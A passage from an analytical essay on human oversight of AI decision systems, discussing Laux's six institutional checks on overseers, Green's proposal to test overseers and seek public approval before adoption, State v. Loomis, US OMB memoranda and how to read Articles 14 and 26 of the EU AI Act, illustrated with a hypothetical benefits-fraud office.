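The paper appeared in October 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft. Laux read the European Commission's 2021 proposal and the amendments that the Council and the European Parliament wanted, so some of the wording he discusses differs from the final law. He uses the draft mainly as an example and does not tie his principles to its rules. He complains that the draft requires effective oversight but gives little guidance on how to achieve it. His paper does not establish whether the final Act requires any of his six checks.

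### First-degree and second-degree oversight

Laux first asks whether an overseer has "counterfactual influence", meaning that the person could change the initial decision. First-degree overseers have this influence, such as a doctor who considers an AI system's diagnosis before choosing a treatment, or a judge who reads a defendant's risk score before deciding on bail. Second-degree overseers can only correct the decision afterwards, through a review, an audit or an appeal.

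Both kinds can exist in one organisation. At Meta, human moderators decide whether to remove some flagged posts, which makes them first-degree overseers. The company's Oversight Board hears appeals against those decisions and is a second-degree overseer. In 2022 the Board restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had removed from Facebook.

By Laux's definition, the caseworker in the benefits office seems to be a first-degree overseer of referrals to the fraud investigators but a second-degree overseer of the initial hold, because the caseworker can lift the hold only after it takes effect.

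Fully automated systems are harder to classify. Suppose a bank's software rejects every card payment whose fraud score exceeds a threshold. Nobody judges the individual payments, but the engineers who chose the threshold influenced every decision. Laux would decide case by case whether developers count as first-degree overseers. If they never did, oversight of a fully automated system might amount to no more than the power to press a stop button, which he considers a very thin requirement. He would give developers some of the duty where a system keeps changing in use and the organisation using it could not oversee it effectively alone. Somebody also chose the score at which the benefits office's system flags an application, and that choice probably affects more applicants than any one caseworker does.

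### Two ways to fail

Overseers can fail because they lack competence, which for Laux covers both missing skills and ordinary errors of judgment. These errors include automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people prefer a human prediction even after seeing that the algorithm is more accurate. Organisations tend to introduce AI systems where the systems outperform people, which makes the overseer's job harder. In-Mind gives the example of an AI tool that diagnoses 90 percent of cases correctly, overseen by doctors who get 80 percent right. The doctors would have to know which 10 percent of the tool's diagnoses are wrong.

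Laux thinks the two degrees of oversight may be prone to different errors. In experiments by Jennifer Logg and colleagues, lay people followed advice more readily when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's advice and their own judgment, or when they had experience in forecasting. Laux infers that an untrained reviewer who must choose between the system and a human colleague may side with the system more often than an untrained first-degree overseer would. Experts may instead trust themselves too much. The inference is tentative, and he wants tests on each local system. If he is right, a poorly trained reviewer at the benefits office could reinstate false flags that the caseworker had correctly rejected.

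The other failing is bad incentives. Overseers may have too little time to form their own view, or be tired and bored. They may also have money at stake, like an auditor who hopes the client will rehire the firm. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

Laux combines the two failings with the two degrees of oversight to get four areas of concern, which he labels A to D. The examples here are from the benefits office.

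| | First-degree oversight | Second-degree oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of competence | A: the caseworker cannot tell a false flag from a sound one | B: the auditor does not know how to test the flags for bias |
| Wrong incentives | C: the manager rewards caseworkers for closing files quickly | D: the auditor wants the software company's next contract |

The matrix is useful because a remedy for one area may do nothing for another. For example, more training will not help a caseworker who has only four minutes for each file.

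Area C may get worse as AI systems improve. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) starts from a result by Bastani and Cachon that if an employer pays people for accurate results, the payment needed to keep them checking rises as the AI system's error rate falls, in inverse proportion. Suppose that checking a flag properly takes the caseworker €1 worth of effort and always reveals whether the flag is wrong, and that the office pays a bonus for every correct decision. If one flag in ten is wrong, checking raises the chance of a bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least €10 to make the effort worthwhile. If one flag in a hundred is wrong, the bonus must be at least €100.

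The proposed solution is to mix in "sentinel" tasks, which are used to audit the worker, and to pay a bonus for good work on them. The incentive then depends on how often the office audits, not on how often the system errs. A public office may not want to pay bonuses, but whatever their contract, caseworkers who almost never find a false flag have little reason to keep looking, and planting some false flags would give them a reason.

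### The six principles

Laux turns Sztompka's principle of legitimacy into a principle of justification. People expect a public office to be competent, so an office that relies on human overseers should be able to show that they perform well. The principle addresses all four areas, including competence and incentives. For incentives, an office could test how workload or pay affects the quality of oversight. The skills tested would differ between roles. A doctor who uses an AI system needs to know medicine and how to work with the system, whereas an auditor of the same system may need statistics more than a full medical education.

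On an Oxford Internet Institute podcast (2026), Laux contrasted this with a checklist. An employer can hand the overseer two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad, and tick a box. To find out whether the instructions work, somebody has to test the overseer afterwards. Laux conceded that testing is slow and costly, while checklists are fast, cheap and easy to use on a large scale.

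Such tests are possible, though. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) reports an experiment in which people who label data for AI systems worked more accurately with clear rules than with vaguer standards. Higher pay also improved their accuracy. Labelling data is much simpler than judging a benefit claim, so the results may not carry over, but an office could run the same comparison on its own instructions.

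Deciding what to measure is harder. Most people agree that an overseer of a medical device should prevent deaths, but they agree much less about what makes a fraud check fair. Laux warns that written justifications can create an illusion of certainty about such values. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find a similar difficulty in enforcing the Act's provision on automation bias. Proving that the bias distorted a decision requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, which is often unknown. They also point out that the provider must make overseers aware of the bias but does not control some of its causes, such as motivation and working conditions. Companies that follow harmonised European technical standards are presumed to comply, and Laux and Ruschemeier want those standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI.

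Proof of competence may also become outdated. Gaube and colleagues describe a dilemma in which people who rely on AI systems get less practice and gradually lose the expertise they need to oversee those systems. A caseworker who passed a test before the fraud system arrived might fail the same test three years later.

The idea of periodical mandates comes from elections and fixed terms of office. Under the draft Act, providers would check their own systems or have this done by a notified body, an outside organisation that a state designates to assess products or systems against EU requirements. Laux fears that if providers can choose their auditors, the auditors will go easy on them to win repeat business, especially when the client is a very large technology company. Regular rotation would give auditors less reason to please any one client. The principle therefore addresses area D, the incentives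 of second-degree overseers. Laux does not apply it to first-degree overseers such as caseworkers. However, a new auditor may know little about the system, so rotation can harm competence in area B.

The principle of collective decisions draws on Braithwaite's point that one corrupt or careless juror has less effect when others share the decision. Laux expects this to help with incentives in areas C and D. It may also improve competence in A and B, because people with different backgrounds notice different things, and individual errors can cancel out when a group combines its judgments. If three reviewers are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 90 percent of the time.

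But group members may copy whoever speaks first, drift towards extreme positions or amplify each other's mistakes. The result can depend on whether the group decides by majority vote or unanimously. Laux therefore marks the gains in competence as highly uncertain. Sharing a decision can also blur responsibility, as Gaube and colleagues found in their hiring case.

The draft Act required two overseers only for biometric identification, in Article 14(5), and didn't explain why. This puzzles Laux, who suggests that the rule might guard against bad incentives. If lawmakers wanted better judgment, he argues, they should have added a third person, because combining two people's judgments almost never brings any gain.

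This seems slightly hasty, because a rule that both people must confirm a match gives each of them a veto rather than combining their judgments. If each would wrongly confirm a false match 20 percent of the time, and they err independently, both will do so only 4 percent of the time. They will also reject more genuine matches, but lawmakers could reasonably accept that where a false match can lead to an innocent person's arrest.

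Laux's fourth principle is the limited competence of institutions, where "competence" means legal power, not skill. The principle comes from the separation of powers and the suspicion that institutions tend to expand their remit. If an authority becomes known for understanding AI, other bodies may defer to it until nobody is in a position to contradict it. The principle mainly addresses area D. For the benefits office, it would mean at least that the team that bought the fraud system should not also make the final judgment on whether it works.

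Dividing power is hard to justify when only one body has the necessary skill, because it moves decisions to people who understand them less. Laux would therefore set up several second-degree institutions with comparable technical skill, so that they can check each other. He also thinks competition between providers of oversight could work and might improve their skill (area B), though he marks the effect on skill as uncertain. His analogy is the rivalry between Airbus and Boeing over cockpit design. Airbus favoured automation that can overrule the pilot to prevent human error, while Boeing favoured letting the pilot overrule the automation.

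The aircraft analogy offers little reassurance about auditors. Aircraft makers compete for business from airlines, which do not want their planes to crash. If auditors compete for business from the companies they audit, the most lenient may win, which is the problem rotation was supposed to solve. Competition would probably help only if someone other than the audited company chose the auditor.

Justiciability and accountability come from the right to take both the state and private parties to court. Laux had two mechanisms in mind, appeals and liability. Appeals let an affected person challenge a first-degree overseer's decision, so they address areas A and C. Liability for intent or negligence could cover overseers of both degrees, and thus all four areas, much as malpractice law already applies to doctors. Both mechanisms depend on information, because an applicant who does not know that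 a system flagged the claim, or why the caseworker agreed, has little basis for a challenge.

Liability could also worsen the problem Elish calls the moral crumple zone. If applicants could sue the caseworker personally, the city might be even more tempted to let the caseworker take the blame for a workload the city had set. Laux does not discuss this risk. Making the office liable instead, and leaving it to deal with its staff, would avoid most of the problem.

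The last principle, transparency, corresponds to what Sztompka calls open communication. Laux applies it to the oversight as well as the AI system and expects it to help in all four areas. The public should be able to learn whether a human is really involved, because people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, which gives organisations a reason to pretend that one is. If overseers themselves use AI, the office should disclose that, along with the methods and data. It should also publish the results of any tests of its overseers.

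For the benefits office, this might mean an annual page stating how many flags caseworkers rejected, how many planted false flags they caught and how much time they had per file. Laux requires that lay people be able to understand the figures, because publication can fail if they cannot. Publishing figures can also encourage the gaming that worried O'Neill. A high rejection rate could mean that caseworkers are careful, that the AI system is bad or that staff reject more flags because a high rate looks good.

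### Incentives more than competence

Laux uses a table to summarise the effects he expects. A plus sign marks a positive influence, a minus sign a negative one, and an asterisk high uncertainty.

| Principle | A: first-degree, competence | B: second-degree, competence | C: first-degree, incentives | D: second-degree, incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | + | + | + | + |
| Periodical mandates | n/a | −* | n/a | + |
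| Collective decisions | +* | +* | + | + |
| Limited competence of institutions | n/a | +* | n/a | + |
| Justiciability and accountability | + | + | + | + |
| Transparency | + | + | + | + |

All the asterisks and the only minus sign are in the competence columns. Laux concludes that his principles should improve incentives wherever they apply, but that their effect on competence is less certain. This is roughly what one would expect, since democracies developed many of these devices to stop people from abusing power. For example, a jury of twelve is harder to bribe than a single juror, but its size does not teach any juror to interpret a DNA test.

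The plus signs are predictions, and Laux did not measure any of them. Some look optimistic. An appeal corrects one decision, but it makes the caseworker more competent only if somebody explains the outcome to them. Publishing poor test results likewise does not improve anyone's skill until the office responds with training or different staff. Justification is the only one of the six checks that directly requires competence, so much of the proposal's value for areas A and B seems to depend on offices doing the expensive testing.

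The minus sign marks the clearest conflict between two principles. Suppose an auditor needs two years to understand a city's benefits rules and software, and the city changes auditors every three years. Each auditor is then fully competent for only one year. Ten-year terms would raise that to eight years, but would also give the auditor time to become friendly with the software company's managers. Laux proposes combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence, but does not say how long a term should be. The right length presumably depends on how complicated the system is and how much money the auditor stands to lose.

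### What the proposal leaves open

Laux based the principles on a theory about public power and designed them primarily for public bodies. He claims only that they may also be useful in the private sector. Some are easier to apply there than others. A private employer can test its overseers and hear appeals, but it may have good commercial reasons not to publish everything.

Laux also does not promise that his principles will make AI systems safe. They are a framework for local arrangements, and oversight is only one way of managing risk. In-Mind cites his warning that overseers should not have to catch every risk that the rest of the process has missed.

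The goal of good oversight is also unsettled. Institutions might only have to remove obstacles to good decisions, such as bias or bribery, or they might have to produce good decisions, which requires knowing, or at least deciding, what a good decision is. Laux thinks people can agree on benchmarks for safety more easily than on benchmarks for fairness. In the benefits office, they might agree on how many false flags caseworkers missed but disagree on how many honest applicants it is acceptable to delay for each fraudster caught.

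Finally, Laux rejects the conclusion that machines should replace unreliable overseers. He acknowledges that someone could read his principles as requiring humans to keep proving that they outperform AI systems. But he sees the point of oversight as keeping technology under human control, and he intends the checks only to prevent the worst failures and improve the overseers' work. His position is harder to apply if careful tests show that caseworkers make the system's decisions worse and no training helps. The principle of justification then counts against the oversight, but Laux does not want to remove the human. He could consistently argue that the city should stop using the system, though he does not say so explicitly.

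### Gates and switches

Laux returned to the definition of an overseer in March 2026, working with Kevin Baum. They replace the spatial language of "in" and "on" the loop with a causal distinction. A person's involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without it, and corrective if the process runs without the person, who can step in to prevent or change its output.

Corrective involvement takes three forms, which differ in timing. Baum and Laux call overseers who act in real time synchronous and those who review the logs later asynchronous. Anticipatory overseers set limits before the system acts.

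Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply the anticipatory mode to AI agents, which carry out long series of actions by themselves. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approved every reply, she would lose the benefit of the agent, and if she only reviewed overall patterns, she could miss the things she cares about, such as the confidentiality of unpublished work. So she writes down rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must refer a matter to her, then revises them after inspecting what it did. Baum and colleagues see this as an addition to real-time intervention, because the rules determine when she has to step in. In the benefits office, a manager could similarly forbid the system to hold more than a certain number of applications without human approval.

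Baum and Laux argue that oversight in the legal sense is always a corrective role. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the operation consciously, is in a position to do so, and can intervene when necessary to reduce AI risks substantially. They contrast Article 14 with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. As worded, Article 22 seems to require that a human take part in the decision, while Article 14 requires that the oversight be effective. A person who mechanically approves everything might therefore satisfy the wording of Article 22 but not that of Article 14.

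In 2023 the caseworker who had to sign every referral counted as a first-degree overseer, though perhaps a bad one. By the 2026 definition, signing is part of making the decision, so it isn't oversight. An office whose only human safeguard is a required signature would then have no overseer, however well it had tested or paid the people who sign.

"Constitutive" and "corrective", however, are not equivalent to "first-degree" and "second-degree". The 2023 paper used both pairs of terms, but the distinction between constitutive and corrective has since changed. A supervisor who can stop a referral before it goes out is corrective in the 2026 sense, but can still change the initial decision, which defined first-degree oversight in 2023. For the benefits office, the two schemes seem to compare as follows.

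| Person | 2023 classification | 2026 classification |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker who must sign each referral | First-degree overseer | Constitutive; signing alone is not oversight |
| Supervisor who can stop a referral before it goes out | First-degree overseer | Corrective, synchronous |
| Analyst who reviews the week's flags and has the system adjusted | Second-degree overseer | Corrective, asynchronous |
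| Person who sets limits before the system runs | Open for developers, case by case | Corrective, anticipatory |
| Panel that hears an appeal months later | Second-degree overseer | Outside the stated focus |

The last row matters for the institutional reading because Baum and Laux focus on what people do while a system is in operation. A weekly review that feeds back into the running system fits their scheme, but auditing past decisions falls outside its stated focus. Baum and colleagues likewise consider audits and organisational governance valuable but distinct from human oversight, which they treat as a practice during operation. This is not a retraction of the 2023 case for audits and appeals, but it does suggest that some of the checks Laux recommends support oversight without being oversight in Article 14's sense.

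### One person in both roles

The caseworker can be both a signatory and an overseer. Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles, provided that the office keeps them separate. Gaube and colleagues allow the same, giving the example of a radiologist who corrects a diagnostic system's error in one report and also tells the people responsible for the system that it keeps making the same mistake. Similarly, a caseworker who notices that the system flags everyone with two employers, and has the training and authority to get it stopped, is overseeing the system as well as signing off individual decisions.

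The combination has advantages, since someone who handles the files every day knows them well. But caseworkers then oversee a process they help to run, which creates conflicts of interest and makes automation bias more dangerous. Baum and Laux add that long use of a system can shape how a person thinks. They describe an intensive-care doctor whose sense of which patients are in danger comes partly from the warning system, and who still relies on that sense when overruling the system. A caseworker who has learned what fraud looks like from five years of flags might find it just as hard to form an independent view.

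Besides an independent overseer at a higher level, Baum and Laux suggest designing the system to show when the person's judgment differs from an independent benchmark. The benefits office could, for instance, have caseworkers assess some applications without seeing whether the system had flagged them, and compare the results. Baum and Laux do not think that either measure removes the conflict between the two roles. They accept that in some offices the person who signs is the only plausible overseer.

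## The case for proof and public approval before use

An office may pay for a system and leave some honest applicants waiting weeks for their money before it discovers that the only person able to oversee the system does the job badly. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that the office should test its caseworkers before it adopts the system, and let the public or an elected body decide whether the results are good enough.

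Green calls this "institutional oversight", but it differs from Laux's checks on overseers. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, so his criticism applies mainly to people like the caseworker and much less to auditors.

### What 41 policies ask of people

Green surveyed 41 documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court cases about controversial American risk tools. Some of these tools predict whether defendants will reoffend, and another helps child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, choose which families to investigate. He found the documents by searching for recent laws on AI and privacy, reading academic and news coverage, and looking for material from the tools' vendors and managers. He then sorted the documents by the main principle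 each applies to human oversight.

Twenty documents, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen emphasize human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency's decision is likely to have a high impact. The other seven, among which Green includes the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that people must be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information rather than rely on its output. These abilities are close to those listed in Article 14(4).

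Green's sample is not representative, and ten of the fourteen documents on discretion concern tools he picked because they were controversial. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how common each approach is worldwide. His argument depends only on the three approaches existing and sharing the assumption that people can carry out the oversight expected of them.

### Two charges

Green's first charge is that human overseers cannot do what is expected of them. Although this depends on experiments with overseers, part of the charge can be made without them. A law against "solely" automated decisions may not apply if someone mechanically clicks "approve", and a right to human review afterwards requires the person harmed to ask for it, which many people will not know how to do.

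The second charge is that these policies make bad systems look acceptable. Wisconsin's corrections department predicted that its staff would disagree with risk tools in about 10 percent of cases, and the tool's vendor encouraged staff to override it. Overrides help only if staff choose the right cases. Green argues that if officials trust a system so little that they want frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

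Oversight policies also shift blame onto the people who use the system, as Elish describes. Green gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation, although the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Green thinks the chief and the vendors, who chose to deploy the system, were more responsible.

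Better overseers would not fully answer this second charge. If a system is unjust even when it is accurate, as critics say of police facial recognition, then catching its errors makes the system harder to argue against. However, Green shows only that agencies cite human oversight when they defend their systems, not that they would have given the systems up without it. An agency under pressure to cut costs might well have found another defence.

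### State v. Loomis

Green's main example of the circular reasoning behind such policies is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history. The two sentences added up to eleven years, six of them in initial confinement.

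Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because the vendor kept the scoring method secret and he could not check its accuracy. The court disagreed but set limits. Judges may consider the scores, but not to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. A score also may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. Judges must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. In Loomis's case, the court found that the trial judge had given the scores "little or no weight" and would have imposed the same sentence without them.

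Green considers this a contradiction. A risk tool can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that is not allowed to change any.

The objection works well against what the court said about Loomis's own sentence, but less well against its general rule. A factor can have some influence without being decisive, and factors other than the score may support several different sentences in the same case. The court also listed uses in which a score could clearly make a difference, such as helping to divert low-risk offenders from prison. But it is doubtful that judges can keep a score's influence within these limits. In *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, a ProPublica report in Urban Milwaukee, the law professor Christopher Slobogin pointed out that a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely, regardless of the instructions.

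The court's treatment of evidence supports Green better. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin acknowledged that nobody had completed a study validating COMPAS on the state's population, and that some studies had raised questions about bias against minorities. It responded by requiring written warnings to judges, whereas Green would have kept the tool away from them until its quality improved. The vendor, equivant, subtitled its notice of the ruling, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing".

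### Stage one: a written justification

Under Green's alternative, an agency that wants to use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions must first justify it in a written report.

The report starts with red lines, meaning uses that no amount of accuracy or oversight could make acceptable. Green mentions facial recognition and predictive policing as uses that many scholars and communities would ban. If the system crosses no red line, the agency asks how much discretion the decision needs. Algorithms follow predetermined rules, so they are a poor fit for decisions that require balancing conflicting goals in an individual case.

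The next consideration is the system's trustworthiness, which for Green depends on the system's quality, not on whether people trust it. The agency needs rigorous tests showing that the system is accurate and fair for this particular task. It also needs access to the source code, training data and development history. The higher the stakes, the stronger the evidence must be. Green combines discretion and trustworthiness in a table with four quadrants.

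| | Low need for discretion | High need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy system** | 1: People decide, with the system involved only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit | 2: People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy system** | 3: The system decides, mostly or entirely | 4: People decide, with the system involved only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit |

Deciding whether to delay a sick person's benefit seems to need a lot of discretion, because an odd payment may have an innocent explanation. If the software company refuses to reveal how its model works, the case falls in quadrant 2 and the benefits office should not use the system at all. If the model is open and well tested, the case falls in quadrant 4, where caseworkers still decide without the system by default.

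To overcome that default, the office needs experiments on people using the system. Green would usually begin with laboratory studies of lay people, which are quick and can reveal where the collaboration breaks down. Researchers would then run laboratory tests with practitioners. The office may adopt the system only if the results suggest that it improves human decisions and that staff can oversee it as expected. The office must also plan how to monitor staff afterwards, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

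### Stage two: public approval

The agency then publishes its report and may not use the system until the public or a democratically accountable body has approved it. Green's model for cities is the surveillance ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in December 2018. Crockford (2018) explains in *Cambridge City Council passes surveillance oversight ordinance in unanimous vote* that city agencies need the Council's permission before they buy or use new surveillance technology, and must submit what they already have. According to The Appeal, a department must tell the Council what the technology can do, how it will be used, what it costs and how it might harm civil rights. The Council discusses the reports at a public meeting and approves or rejects the proposal.

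The use policy that the City of Cambridge (2019) drew up a year later allows exceptions. In an emergency, the police may use surveillance technology temporarily and report it within 90 days after the emergency ends. They may also obtain surveillance data from bodies outside the city government without prior approval. A benefits office with a similar exception could perhaps buy fraud scores from a company without seeking approval for the software that produced them.

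A city can also replace an approval requirement with a ban. The ordinance originally let city officials use facial recognition with the Council's approval, but in 2020 the Council voted 9–0 to prohibit it, The Harvard Crimson reported.

For state and federal agencies, Green would extend the American notice-and-comment procedure. An agency that wants to make a rule announces it, invites comments, and explains how the final version takes account of them. Courts often review whether the agency took the comments into account. This gives the public less power than a council vote, because the agency still makes the decision.

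### Where Green and Laux disagree

Green's and Laux's proposals have a lot in common. Laux built Green's demand for proof of competence into his principle of justification, and Green wants monitoring to continue after adoption. But Green starts by presuming that human oversight does not work, and the agency may not bring the system into human decisions until it proves otherwise. Laux keeps fallible overseers at work and relies on his six checks.

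Green therefore puts the decisive check before adoption, when a city can still reject the system without breaking a contract or retraining its staff. This timing also protects the first applicants, since even a good audit would come too late to help them. Laux's checks continue for as long as the system is in use, so they can catch problems that no early test would have found, such as an auditor who has become too friendly with the software company.

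Green and Laux also value human control differently. In quadrant 3, Green would let a trustworthy system decide almost alone, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. Laux sees human control as the purpose of oversight, even where the machine performs better.

### Is there a test that would settle it?

Green leaves the meaning of "improves" to the context, and mentions accuracy and fairness as common standards. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent. Without the system, caseworkers catch 20 of them and delay 30 honest applicants. With it, they catch 35 and delay 90. An experiment can establish these numbers, but not whether catching 15 more fraudsters is worth delaying 60 more honest applicants. This is Laux's worry about illusions of certainty, and Green's second stage answers it fairly well, since elected councillors can make that choice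 openly. They might still choose badly for people on sickness benefit, who are a minority of voters.

Even the factual evidence may be disputed. The Wisconsin opinion cites a New York study that found COMPAS satisfactory and a 2007 California study that could not recommend it for individuals. A later California study found it reliable, although the COMPAS scale for violence fell short of the conventional standard. An agency could probably have written a respectable justification by citing the favourable studies, so someone independent would have to choose or review the evidence.

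Green's demand is also one-sided. He accepts that some algorithms predict more accurately and fairly than public servants, yet the office never had to test its caseworkers' unaided judgment before relying on it. If caseworkers delay more honest applicants without the system than with it, rejecting the system also does harm. Green replies that an agency can reform its decisions in other ways, but a fair experiment should measure the existing process as strictly as the new one.

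Laboratory results may not carry over to the office. A caseworker in a study has no backlog and knows that somebody is watching. Green himself notes that judges' use of algorithms can shift over time and that practitioners' responses depend on local details. A trial in the office would be more realistic but expose real applicants to an unapproved system. One compromise is to run the system on incoming applications without acting on its flags, and have some caseworkers assess copies of the files with the flags visible.

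An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a draft, proposed adding randomised trials of human oversight to the Act's conformity assessments, the checks a high-risk system must pass before sale. Under this proposal, nobody should deploy a system in its tested form if oversight could not prevent its biases. The proposal would fit EU law more easily than a council vote would, but a trial before sale would test whichever people the provider recruited, not the city's caseworkers. It would also leave the decision further from the public. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns that the Act's reliance on technical standards and conformity assessments risks shifting regulatory power to private actors.

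### Companies and updates

Green designed the proposal for governments. A bank or an employer could carry out most of stage one, though it might resist publishing the report and its vendor might refuse to share source code. Stage two is harder to apply to companies, which have no equivalent of a city council to approve their systems. A regulator could approve the riskiest private systems, but it could hardly hold a public hearing for every firm that wants software to sort job applications.

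Software also changes after approval. According to the Tenth Amendment Center, Cambridge requires new approval when a department wants to use technology it already has in a new way, but an update may change a system's results without changing its use. If the benefits office lowers the score at which the system flags an application, the system's purpose stays the same, but many more people wait for their money. Green's monitoring might reveal this, but he does not say which changes should require new approval. Requiring it for every update might lead the office to put off useful repairs, while never requiring it would eventually leave the office using a different system from the one the Council approved. Yearly review is a partial solution. City of Boston's *Boston's Use of Surveillance Technology* describes an annual report on which the City Council can act if it wants departments to change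 how they use a technology.

### What governments now require

Green found in 2022 that no policy required testing how people worked with an algorithm before deploying it. The closest rule since then is probably an April 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces this memorandum and its predecessor under President Biden to the same decade of advocacy. Both memoranda require agencies to have minimum practices in place before they use AI, so the idea has survived a change of administration.

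The 2025 memorandum covers "high-impact" AI. A system that detects benefit fraud is presumed to be high-impact if its output is a principal basis for an agency's decision. Agencies must test such a system before deployment and complete an impact assessment. Someone within the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The signature makes it harder to blame front-line staff later, which is one of Green's aims. The agency must also state in the assessment what reassessment will follow a significant modification, which OMB defines as a change to the system or its use that makes earlier evaluations misleading. Lowering the benefits office's threshold could well be such a change.

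Agencies had a year to document that they follow these practices, and must stop using high-impact systems that do not comply. But small pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and its justification.

The memorandum covers much of Green's first stage, with one large gap. It requires training and assessment for the staff who operate these systems, but does not require an experiment showing that the staff catch the systems' mistakes. It leaves out his second stage. Agencies must give the public a chance to comment where appropriate and use the comments in their decisions, but they do not need approval from anyone outside the agency. The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment also involves no public vote.

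## Does the wording of the AI Act support the institutional reading?

A city may adopt all six of Laux's checks because they seem sensible, but the final text of the AI Act determines whether it would break the law by adopting none of them and relying on one capable caseworker.

The claim that the Act supports institutional checks can mean that Article 14 itself requires checks on overseers, that the Act as a whole requires them, or only that the Act permits them and leaves the choice to whoever runs the system. The third reading is easy to accept, because nothing in the Act stops an office from rereading a sample of its caseworkers' files. The first two need different evidence. For example, a record-keeping requirement in another article would support the claim about the whole Act but not the claim about Article 14.

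### What "effectively" requires

The most promising word for the institutional reading is "effectively". Article 14(1) requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, which sounds like a requirement for a result rather than a procedure.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue, in discussing automation bias, that Article 14 makes effectiveness the legal standard. They therefore reject the argument that a software company enables overseers to "remain aware" of the bias by putting a warning in the manual, whether or not anyone takes it in. In their view, the standard becomes meaningless if the company never finds out whether its warning works. The same reasoning seems to apply to oversight in general. If the law requires a result, someone has to check whether it occurs, and that already involves some checking of the overseer.

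Article 9 offers a less obvious argument. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, Article 9(6) requires testing to ensure that a high-risk system meets all the requirements in the same section of the Act, including Article 14. Under Article 9(8), the provider must test before sale, against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. Together, these paragraphs arguably require the software company to show that people can in fact oversee the fraud system. One threshold might be that trained testers reject at least 80 percent of the false flags.

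In 2023, Laux thought it would go too far to infer from the draft Act a duty to test oversight empirically. Even if he was too cautious, such a test would show only that the design allows good oversight, not how the city's caseworkers perform two years later with a backlog.

The word "can" in Article 14(1) supports the same reading. A rule that cars must be designed so that people can drive them safely would cover brakes and mirrors in detail, but it would not require anyone to sit beside the driver. "Effectively" sets a demanding standard for the system's design, but it is much less clear that it sets one for the organisation that uses the system.

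The organisation's own duty, in Article 26(2), is to assign overseers with the "necessary" competence, training, authority and support. The article does not contain the word "effectively", but "necessary" presumably means necessary for effective oversight, since Article 26(2) would otherwise have no purpose. Laux and Ruschemeier likewise argue that Article 14 should determine what competence and support are necessary. On this interpretation, an office could breach Article 26(2) by not providing a colleague's second opinion to caseworkers who need one to do the job properly. But this duty would depend on what those caseworkers need, so it would not amount to a general rule that somebody must review every overseer.

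### What the two-person rule implies

Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm a match before a deployer acts on remote biometric identification. The usual objection to extending this rule is that lawmakers would have said so if they had wanted a second person elsewhere. That is a good objection to requiring two caseworkers to confirm every fraud flag, but a weaker one to milder checks, such as reviewing a monthly sample of decisions. Lawmakers may have chosen not to require a second person for every decision without having considered and rejected sampling.

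Article 14(5) requires the oversight measures described in paragraph 3 to ensure confirmation by two people. This link to oversight measures supports the institutional reading more than the number of people does, because it means that an "oversight measure" can be a rule about how people divide their work, not only a screen, button or manual. Since oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, a defender of the institutional reading can argue that in some risky settings, only measures that include a check on the overseer are enough.

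The final text also made the biometric rule stricter than the Commission's 2021 proposal, which required two people to verify and confirm the match. They must now do so "separately" and have the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 12(3)(d) also requires that the system's logs be able to record who they were. For this one kind of system, the Act therefore makes two people share the decision and allows an investigator who discovers a false match to find out who approved it.

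This arrangement is still modest. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person using the system, so two colleagues who report to the same manager would satisfy it. For the benefits office, Article 12 does not expressly require logs that identify the caseworker who confirmed a flag.

### Freedom to organise, and a duty to describe

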